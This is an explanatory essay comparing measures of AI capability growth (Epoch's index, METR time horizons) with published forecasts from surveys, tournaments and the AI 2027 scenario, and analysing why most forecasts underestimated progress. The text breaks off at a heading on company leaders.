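| Year to the end of March | Gain on Epoch's index | Growth in METR's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 7 points | 9 times |
| 2023–24 | less than 1 point | almost none |
| 2024–25 | 18 points | 17 times |
| 2025–26 | 14 points | 12 times |

The leading models in those months were first GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. Next, Claude 3 Opus led the index, while a later version of GPT-4 had the longest time horizon. By March 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro led the index, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at an hour. A year later the leaders were GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

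The horizon figures from 2023 onwards use METR's revised tasks. On the original tasks, the horizon grew by a factor of 1.6 in 2023–24 and 6.5 in 2024–25, so the pause and recovery are less pronounced. The yearly gains also depend on the starting month. GPT-4 came out in mid-March 2023, so the slow year begins just after a big advance. Measured from June to June, the three gains on the index since 2023 are 4, 18 and 15 points. The size of the smallest gain is also uncertain, because the 90% intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are each about seven to nine points wide.

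The leading models' scores almost stopped rising for a time. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year, longer than any model since. The top model has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024, and the typical leader has stayed there for about seven weeks.

METR's horizon was about 2.4 seconds for GPT-2 and 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind ChatGPT at its launch. A person who saw GPT-2 and then nothing until ChatGPT met a roughly fifteenfold increase at once, an example of the first-encounter leap. If that person took it for a normal year's progress, the guess was far too high both for the years before, when the horizon grew by a factor of two or three a year, and for 2023–24. But from March 2024 to March 2026 the horizon grew by a factor of 14 a year on average on the revised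 tasks, so the same guess would have been about right for that period.

Someone who went straight from GPT-2 to GPT-4 saw the time horizon grow more than a hundredfold, far more than it has in any single year. A time horizon also doesn't measure how impressive a model feels. An increase from 36 seconds to five minutes may change a person's life less than going from a program that produces rambling text to one that answers questions.

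### Objections to the measurements

Marcus and Davis admired the care behind METR's tasks but thought the vertical axis of its graph made little sense. They argued that the time a person needs depends on the length of a text or how well they know the subject, which may have little to do with what is hard for a model. They thought one could probably assemble two sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one averaging 30 seconds per task for people and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. If so, GPT-4's four-minute horizon reflects METR's choice of tasks.

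METR's own revision supports the objection. More than half of the tasks in the new set were added or altered, and one GPT-4 version's horizon fell by more than half as a result. But the horizon grew about 200-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. If models had not really improved, the choice of tasks would have to inflate the newer model's result about 200 times as much as the older one's. The objection is therefore much stronger against a statement such as "GPT-4 can do four-minute tasks" than against the claim that models have improved quickly.

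They also complained that METR, in its publicity, generalized from software to everything else. Three months later, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields. Horizons in those fields grew exponentially at similar rates, but from very different levels, and METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support. METR has thus largely conceded that its results were overinterpreted, but it has also produced evidence that rapid growth isn't limited to software.

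When the Mythos result came out, Marcus objected that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the key problem with this kind of AI. The 80% horizon partly addresses this objection. It is far shorter than the 50% horizon, but METR finds that it grows at a very similar rate. It still doesn't cover work in which one failure in five would be unacceptable.

The human times may be wrong. Nathan Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR had only 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task, for the 97 tasks that make up most of the original tasks longer than one minute. METR recruited participants largely through its employees' professional contacts and paid them by the hour, so slow workers earned more, although it also paid bonuses for speed. On a few jobs from METR's own software, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than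 the hired participants. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

METR did not comment on Witkin's article before publication. It acknowledges on its website that its task times are probably longer than an expert would need, because the participants lack the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. The original paper argued that even a tenfold error in the times would not change the trend, which is true if the error is the same for all tasks.

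Witkin doubts that METR exaggerates the length of short and long tasks by the same factor. Knowing the code in advance may save little time on a one-minute task but most of the time on a ten-hour one. If so, METR exaggerates long tasks more, which makes growth look too fast. METR's horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in just under 35 months, doubling every 4.5 months. By a rough calculation, if the times for the longest tasks are ten times too long and those for the shortest are correct, the doubling time becomes eight months. Growth would still be exponential, but most of the speed-up could disappear.

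The January 2026 revision made this worse in one respect. METR had timed people on 6 of its 14 longest tasks before the revision, and on only 5 of 31 afterwards. The times for the rest are estimates. Epoch's index doesn't use human times, so this problem can't explain the speed-up there.

Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. A computer scores them automatically, nothing changes unless the model changes it, few tasks involve scarce resources, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. In the original paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR agrees that models do worse on messy work, and found in a later study that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. These problems mean a 12-hour horizon exaggerates how much of a real 12-hour job a model can take over. They don't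 by themselves show whether performance has improved more slowly on messy work than on tidy tasks.

Some of the improvement may come from training aimed at the tests. About a third of the tasks in the collection that supplied most of METR's set have published solutions, which a model may have memorized. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks fell in the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 were competing. The topics of these tasks are public, so a company could raise its score, perhaps unintentionally, by training on similar problems. Developers can also train for the benchmarks in the Epoch index, and Epoch acknowledges that this can make some models look more capable than they are. Epoch runs some of the tests itself, which guards against developers publishing only their most flattering scores but not against training for the tests.

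### Which abilities sped up

On both measures, progress nearly paused after GPT-4 and then became faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined how general this change was by comparing four measures. It fitted eight types of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the later part. The Epoch index, METR's horizons and a combined mathematics index all showed strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023. The best fit was a one-time jump when reasoning models arrived, after which those models improved two to three times as fast as others. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is unclear.

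The fourth measure, WeirdML, tests whether a model can write working machine-learning code in five attempts without outside tools. It showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. Epoch suggests this is because companies haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

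The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer. Companies can therefore use large-scale reinforcement learning in these fields, in which a model attempts huge numbers of problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have quickened as much where answers are harder to check. The post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth to this kind of training and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of companies' computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly.

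Models have improved much more slowly at answering questions without writing out their reasoning first. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured this ability across 43 benchmarks and found that leading models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models can answer at that rate has doubled only about once a year since 2019.

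## Short-term forecasts scored against results

In surveys and tournaments that have reached their end dates, most forecasters underestimated how much language models would improve over one to three years. This is the opposite of Licklider's maxim, which implies that short-term forecasts should be too high. Superforecasters often missed by more than AI specialists did. Errors about AI's wider effects were less consistent. Forecasters underestimated revenue, for example, but one group greatly overestimated public concern about AI.

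### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best scores on two benchmarks a year later. One was MMLU, the broad test of knowledge on which GPT-3 had scored 44%. The other was MATH, a set of problems from contests for strong high school students. When MATH came out in January 2021, the best model solved about 7% of it. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the superforecasters expected scores of 57% on MMLU and about 13% on MATH for June 2022. They thought any MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The actual scores were 68% and 50%, so the pace ratio (actual gain divided by forecast gain) was about 1.8 on MMLU and about 7 on MATH.

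The superforecasters had some reason to forecast low scores on MATH. The MATH paper had reported that larger models did only slightly better than small ones, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if this continued. Steinhardt's own MATH forecast was even lower than theirs, although he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. In mid-2022 he forecast scores on MATH and MMLU for July 2023 and was much more accurate. His forecast was slightly too high for MATH, where the result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and slightly too low for MMLU, where it fell at the 66th.

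A broader set of questions from the same period had more mixed results. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. The questions looked between six months and more than six years ahead, and accurate forecasters could win money. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Metaculus gives probabilities for a range of possible values, so if its forecasts are unbiased, results should fall above the median about as often as below it. Across the 69 questions as a whole, Prieto found no evidence of bias. But the forecasts were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. They were also slightly too high for economic measures, such as the market value of technology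 companies, but chance could explain that difference.

Prieto is wary of concluding from these results that AI's abilities advance faster than expected while its effects arrive more slowly, though the results seem to fit that idea. Some of the hardware questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends partly on when conferences take place. Prieto also found no strong evidence that forecasts for about two years ahead were less accurate than those for under a year. That comparison measures the size of the errors, not their direction, so it can't show whether short-range forecasts tend to be too high.

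The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics for it. Participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities that superforecasters and experts had given to the AI results that occurred.

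| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Someone who gives many different events a 10% chance should expect a few of them to happen, so a single row of this table would prove little. The four results together are better evidence, but they are not independent, because the same improvement in language models led to all of them.

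The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore owe as much to enthusiasm for their own field as to knowledge of it.

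Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual participants did not beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no sign that it beat trend extrapolation. Simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The result therefore doesn't mean that a "no change" forecast was accurate for AI, and on MATH it would have been badly wrong.

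The AI forecasts may have been low partly because participants didn't foresee how much companies would spend. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. In 2023, Planned Obsolescence predicted that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader who checked the tournament's full report found that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion with the others. That discussion probably made the experts' forecasts on this question less accurate.

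### Forecasts for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025. The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and drew 421 respondents, most of them through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whereas the median date in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers was 2047.

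Epoch AI published the median forecasts alongside the results. The pace ratios in the last column follow from its figures.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
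| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.1 |

This unusually bullish group's benchmark forecasts were roughly right, and its large misses were underestimates. Only its SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high. Some respondents had argued that companies train their models specifically to do well on that benchmark, and others that scores had reached the steep part of an S-shaped curve and would climb quickly. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and isn't sure why scores didn't reach 90%.

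The largest benchmark error, on Cybench, was partly due to an outdated baseline. The organizers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. But adding the forecast gain of 27 points to 45% gives 72%, which is still ten points too low. Many respondents had also thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores, since a model good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

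The FrontierMath results are the closest thing to an experiment on how a shock affects forecasts. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to 24%. People who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that o3 had already passed by the end of 2024. The median among people who answered afterwards was about 10% too high, according to Epoch AI. The overall median of 40% was close to the actual score of 40.7% because it combined forecasts that were far too low with others that were somewhat too high.

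So o3 did lead people to overestimate the next year's progress, as the first-encounter account would predict, but it also made their forecasts more accurate. The overestimate may be smaller than it looks, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own test, and o3's highest score when Epoch AI tested it was about 19%. Others overreacted more. In early 2025, a group of just 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7% on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). Epoch AI's analyst had also expected well over 50%, and admits updating too much on o3.

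The forecast of annualized revenue, which is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate, was too low by almost half. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold, so a correct starting figure would have removed only part of the error.

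Public concern is the only short-term measure in the table that respondents clearly overestimated, and it tracks people's attention rather than the models. A few respondents expected concern to rise above 5% as AI took jobs or frightened people. Epoch AI suspects that many others just picked a small round number.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose: 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three increases as having happened, but the grading takes some judgment because OpenAI changed its rating system during the year. Many forecasters had doubted that models could invent truly new threats. They hadn't expected models to give much practical help to people with only basic training, which was enough to meet the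 definition.

Accuracy in forecasting 2025 is weak evidence of whose long-range views to trust. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on the early questions also had no clear relationship with participants' views on risks up to 2100. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the group's staff, who expect very fast progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Each of them did worst on a benchmark where they had overestimated progress.

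### Forecasts for 2026

The AI Digest's respondents chose themselves, but the Forecasting Research Institute selected people for their standing in the field for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, they include prominent computer scientists and economists, policy researchers and employees of the leading AI companies. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

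In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had joined the panel the previous August, compared its forecasts and his own with what had happened. He concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders tended to overestimate it slightly. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

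| Question | Panel | Todd | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | mostly below Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% (experts) | 23% | 33% or more around the end of 2025 |
| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | | 5.7% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | | $100 billion by July 2026 |

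Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. In the panel's first months, only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public thought that models would have nearly solved the benchmark by the end of that year. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision of the test that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Such corrections can raise scores, because a model that solves a problem gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. Even if every error had denied models credit in this way, a score of 94% on the corrected test would correspond to a little over 50% on the old one, still far above 32%.

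LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, is a less reliable example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round of the survey that closed on December 20, 2025. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the round closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030. Todd gives a higher best score for the end of 2025, 53%, perhaps because the benchmark's problems change over time.

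A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five problems. When the experts made their forecasts, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. The experts clearly expected too little, but each problem moves the score by almost seven points, so the score is a poor measure of how far off they were.

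The forecast of AI-assisted work is more useful because it concerns how widely AI is used rather than test scores. The institute's starting figure was about 4.1% of US work hours assisted by AI in November 2024, so a forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 implied almost no growth. The actual figure was 5.7%, a modest surprise. For 2030, the median expert expected 18% and the public 10%.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon. The longest was 1.5 hours when the round opened on April 20, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, with three days of the round left, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview. That was more than four fifths of the gain the experts expected,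 with almost eight months of the year left. It is still the record, so the experts' forecast could still turn out close.

Scoring this question will be difficult. METR's interval for the Mythos preview is so wide that the true horizon could be about half what the experts expected for December, or already twice that. Lee (2026) argues in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this kind of noise makes it hard to tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. If METR can't measure newer models either, the official answer may depend more on whether there are enough hard tasks than on how capable the models are.

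In LEAP's first three rounds, members of the public expected less AI progress than experts did in 71% of the comparisons for 2030 and more in only 21%. If a first encounter with a chatbot makes progress look too fast, the public should expect more than experts do, so these forecasts show no sign of that effect in the public as a whole. The averages could still hide a minority who were reacting to their first encounter, because the panel didn't record when people first used a chatbot.

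### Why so many forecasts were too low

Todd blames his misses partly on a reasonable guess about the trend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would continue at the previous year's faster rate or return to the older, slower one, so he often chose a value about halfway between the two. The faster rate continued, and he had also given too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up again.

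LEAP's time horizon forecasts suggest that its experts expected a return to slower growth. They forecast that the horizon would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April 20 and the end of 2026, doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's trend since 2019. At the faster rate since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, the horizon would reach about 5.8 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six.

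The experts expected a much sharper slowdown after that. They forecast an eight-hour horizon, again at 80% success, in 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 takes only one and a quarter doublings in three to four years. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would pass eight hours in the fall of 2027. On the same occasion, then, the experts gave forecasts near the long-run trend for the next eight months and far below it for the years after. If the trend holds, their longer-range forecast will be the worse underestimate, which would fit the second half of the maxim.

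Expecting progress to slow was reasonable. In the year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, the best score on Epoch's index rose by less than a point, so a forecast of another leap that size would have been badly wrong. When nobody knows which of two trends will continue, forecasting a rate between them is a sensible hedge, although it happened to be wrong in 2025 and 2026.

Todd's other explanation is that he read benchmark scores on a linear scale. He now thinks that a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. The logistic curve relating skill to success supports this for low scores. Going from 2% to 4% takes a gain in skill of 0.7 units and going from 10% to 20% takes 0.8, while going from 10% to 12% takes only 0.2. Doubling a higher score takes a larger gain, such as 1.8 units to go from 40% to 80%.

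A forecaster could have used the curve directly by assuming that the gain in 2026 would match the gain in 2025. During 2025 the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7%, a gain of 3.5 units. The same gain in 2026 would have brought it to 96%, close to what happened. But if the forecaster had started from the 24% that OpenAI announced for o3 in the last days of 2024, the gain in 2025 would have been only 0.8 units and the forecast for the end of 2026 would have been 60%. The right scale would have helped Todd, but a forecaster using it could still have been far off with a slightly different starting point.

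Superforecasters' methods may also have hurt their accuracy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he estimated the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars would provide. He started from 0.27% at the end of 2024, looked at how quickly other technologies had spread, and settled on a doubling every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027. The median expert forecast was 7.3%. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, as companies deal with one city and one regulation after another. This reasoning suits questions about diffusion, but the same caution would produce forecasts that are much too low for a benchmark, where a single new model can double the score in a day.

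Mayland also reads the rules of each question closely. LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. He put the chance at 2% for 2027, because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize. For 2030 he said 40%, about twice the panel's median.

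In September 2026 AI appears to have solved one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations that describe how fluids move. Formal validation could take several years, so Mayland's 2% will probably still score well. Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027 and calls that estimate "woefully off", judging it by the mathematics rather than the date of the award. Mayland's 2% therefore doesn't prove that superforecasters foresaw slow progress or that they underestimated AI.

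### How certain forecasters were

Forecasters can also be wrong about how much they know. In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. They answered with 90% confidence intervals, ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) shows that many of the ranges must be wrong, even though the answers aren't known yet. On one question, about how the best AI system would rank in a programming contest, the intervals were so narrow and scattered that no possible result lay inside more than half of them. At least half of the readers will therefore be wrong on that question, when only a tenth should be.

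Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who thought language models would never be useful. Narrow ranges mean that large surprises will be common in both directions, but we can't infer from them whether people expect too much or too little.

The AI Digest's respondents did better. Their 80% intervals contained the result 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue. Fewer than half of those who answered each question gave an interval, and those who did may have been more used to thinking in probabilities. The respondents were also forecasting only a year ahead, compared with two to six years for Carlini's readers.

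### Limits of the evidence

These surveys and tournaments overlap, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate ones would. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both used MMLU and MATH, and FrontierMath appears in the AI Digest survey, on Metaculus and in LEAP. A few periods of rapid progress on a few benchmarks could therefore account for most of the underestimates. Todd also both took part in LEAP and graded it.

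The results also depend on when the forecasts were made. Those from 2021 and 2022 covered the advances that led to ChatGPT and GPT-4, and those from 2025 and 2026 covered another unusually fast period. None of the main surveys tested one-year forecasts made just after GPT-4's release, when overestimates would have been most likely because people were most impressed and the leading models were about to stop improving for a while. Since then, even specialists in measuring AI have been surprised. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected the speed-up at Anthropic that it reported in November 2026.

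The result also depends on who takes part. The AI Digest's volunteers expected fast progress and came close on benchmarks, while LEAP's more representative experts expected slower progress and guessed too low. A survey of even more bullish people might have produced overestimates for the same months. But the maxim is about people in general, so LEAP's experts and public sample are more relevant to it than enthusiasts who read an AI newsletter.

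Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that models' training data sometimes contain the test questions. OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, has access to many of its problems. If training on test questions inflated the scores, forecasts that were too low for the scores may have been about right for the models' actual ability. This can't be the whole explanation, because forecasters also underestimated revenue, which isn't measured with test questions. Todd's own revenue forecast could be an exception. He expected the leading AI companies to be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, and thinks that may prove too high.

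## Public predictions with dates attached

The surveys and tournaments asked people for numbers and probabilities, and most of the answers about AI's abilities were too low. People who volunteer a date for some advance have tended to expect too much. Jessica Taylor collects such predictions every year, and Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve that fell due in 2025. Ten were false or mostly false. Nine of those ten forecasters had expected too much, and the other, Taylor, had expected too little, doubting that models could solve variants of a certain word puzzle.

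The nine overestimates differ greatly in size. One commentator expected an AI agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another, Aidan McLau, put a 60% chance on an OpenAI reasoning model solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. AI solved one in September 2026, nine months after that deadline. Todd had put only a 7% chance on this happening by December 2027. That forecast was less accurate than McLau's, but only McLau appears in a list of missed deadlines.

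### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the next few years period by period. In this scenario, agents that run personal errands appear in mid-2025 but few people use them, while programming agents start to change how software companies work. In mid-2026, China's government merges the country's AI projects. During 2027, AI takes over all the programming at the leading company and then improves itself into a superintelligence, a system far better than people at every intellectual task.

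In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared 15 of the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and estimated that progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was far slower. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, a gain of 13 points, but it rose to only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points. The forecast missed by only about ten points, but the pace ratio was 2.5/13, or 0.19, which means progress was about a fifth as fast as predicted.

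That ratio depends on which scores are counted. Using the 80% that *Checking in on AI-2027* reported for August would raise it to 8/13, or 0.62. That post's September score was higher than Epoch AI's best for the whole year, so the post probably counted results from more generous test conditions than the graders did.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
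| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

The first three results come from the project, and the only company they name is OpenAI. The last comes from Todd and concerns Anthropic. A pace ratio can also compare predicted and actual times. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted it would reach $500 billion in about two months, but it took about six, so the ratio is roughly a third.

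The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. To stop these from dominating, the project averaged within each category first and got results between 58% and 66%. A plain average of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%.

Progress was slowest on the measure that matters most to the scenario, how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts pointed out that this speed-up had reached only 17% of the predicted pace, and that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction. Part of this gap comes from an error about the starting point. The graders now think AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they believed at the time, and their estimate for the end of 2025 is about what they had originally assumed for the beginning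 of the scenario.

Growth in time horizons was either on schedule or well behind, depending on which forecast is used for comparison. According to the AI Futures Project, METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a model run that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the group's published graph, which contained an error. In the matching run, growth speeds up sharply and the horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The longest 80% horizon METR has measured is 3.1 hours, in May 2026, so it would have to double more than five times in the eight months after that. This prediction may be impossible to grade, because METR has had no usable measurement of a leading model since May.

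In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, with a central figure of about 75%. Some of the rise may come from a change of method, since the graders dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the very slow one for SWE-bench Verified. The speed-up of research was still far behind the story. The largest miss was public attention to AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey the group had chosen. The graders think AI is plainly more prominent than a year earlier and wonder if they chose a poor measure. They also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects. China's best models were about seven months behind the leading American ones, close to the six months in the story.

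Three months later, the measure that had lagged far behind the scenario appeared to have overtaken it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

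This is weaker evidence than the revenue figures. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. But if the estimate is roughly right, people who quoted the 65% as proof that the scenario was too fast drew that conclusion too early.

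### Why a modal scenario looks early

Dividing the predicted waiting time by the pace ratio gives an adjusted wait, and so a new date. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, the wait is 33/0.65, or about 51 months, which ends in mid-2029. At 75%, it is 44 months, ending in December 2028. Both dates assume that the ratio stays constant.

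Kokotajlo and colleagues would not have been shocked by such delays. They later added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, a co-author, had written on his blog Astral Codex Ten at publication that Daniel Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 and that others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four fifths of the possibilities were slower.

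In forecasts like these, the mode usually falls before the median because progress can be late by much more than it can be early. If the most likely date is two years away, progress can arrive at most two years early but could arrive twenty years late. Writing a scenario one period at a time until it reaches an ending, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did, adds to the effect. Suppose a scenario has three steps, each with a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking two years. If the writer always picks the likelier outcome, the scenario ends after 18 months. The chance that all three steps go that quickly is only 22%, and the median total time is three years.

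A pace ratio below 1 therefore doesn't show that the forecasters' real expectations were too high. In April 2025, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, an AI better at programming than the best engineers and much faster and cheaper, was 2030, while the scenario he helped write had it in March 2027. His median implied a wait of about 62 months instead of 23, or a pace ratio of about 0.37. Actual progress was 0.65 to 0.75 of the scenario's pace. His median therefore underestimated the pace by nearly half, if the measured pace is a fair guide to when that coder will arrive.

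### Company leaders

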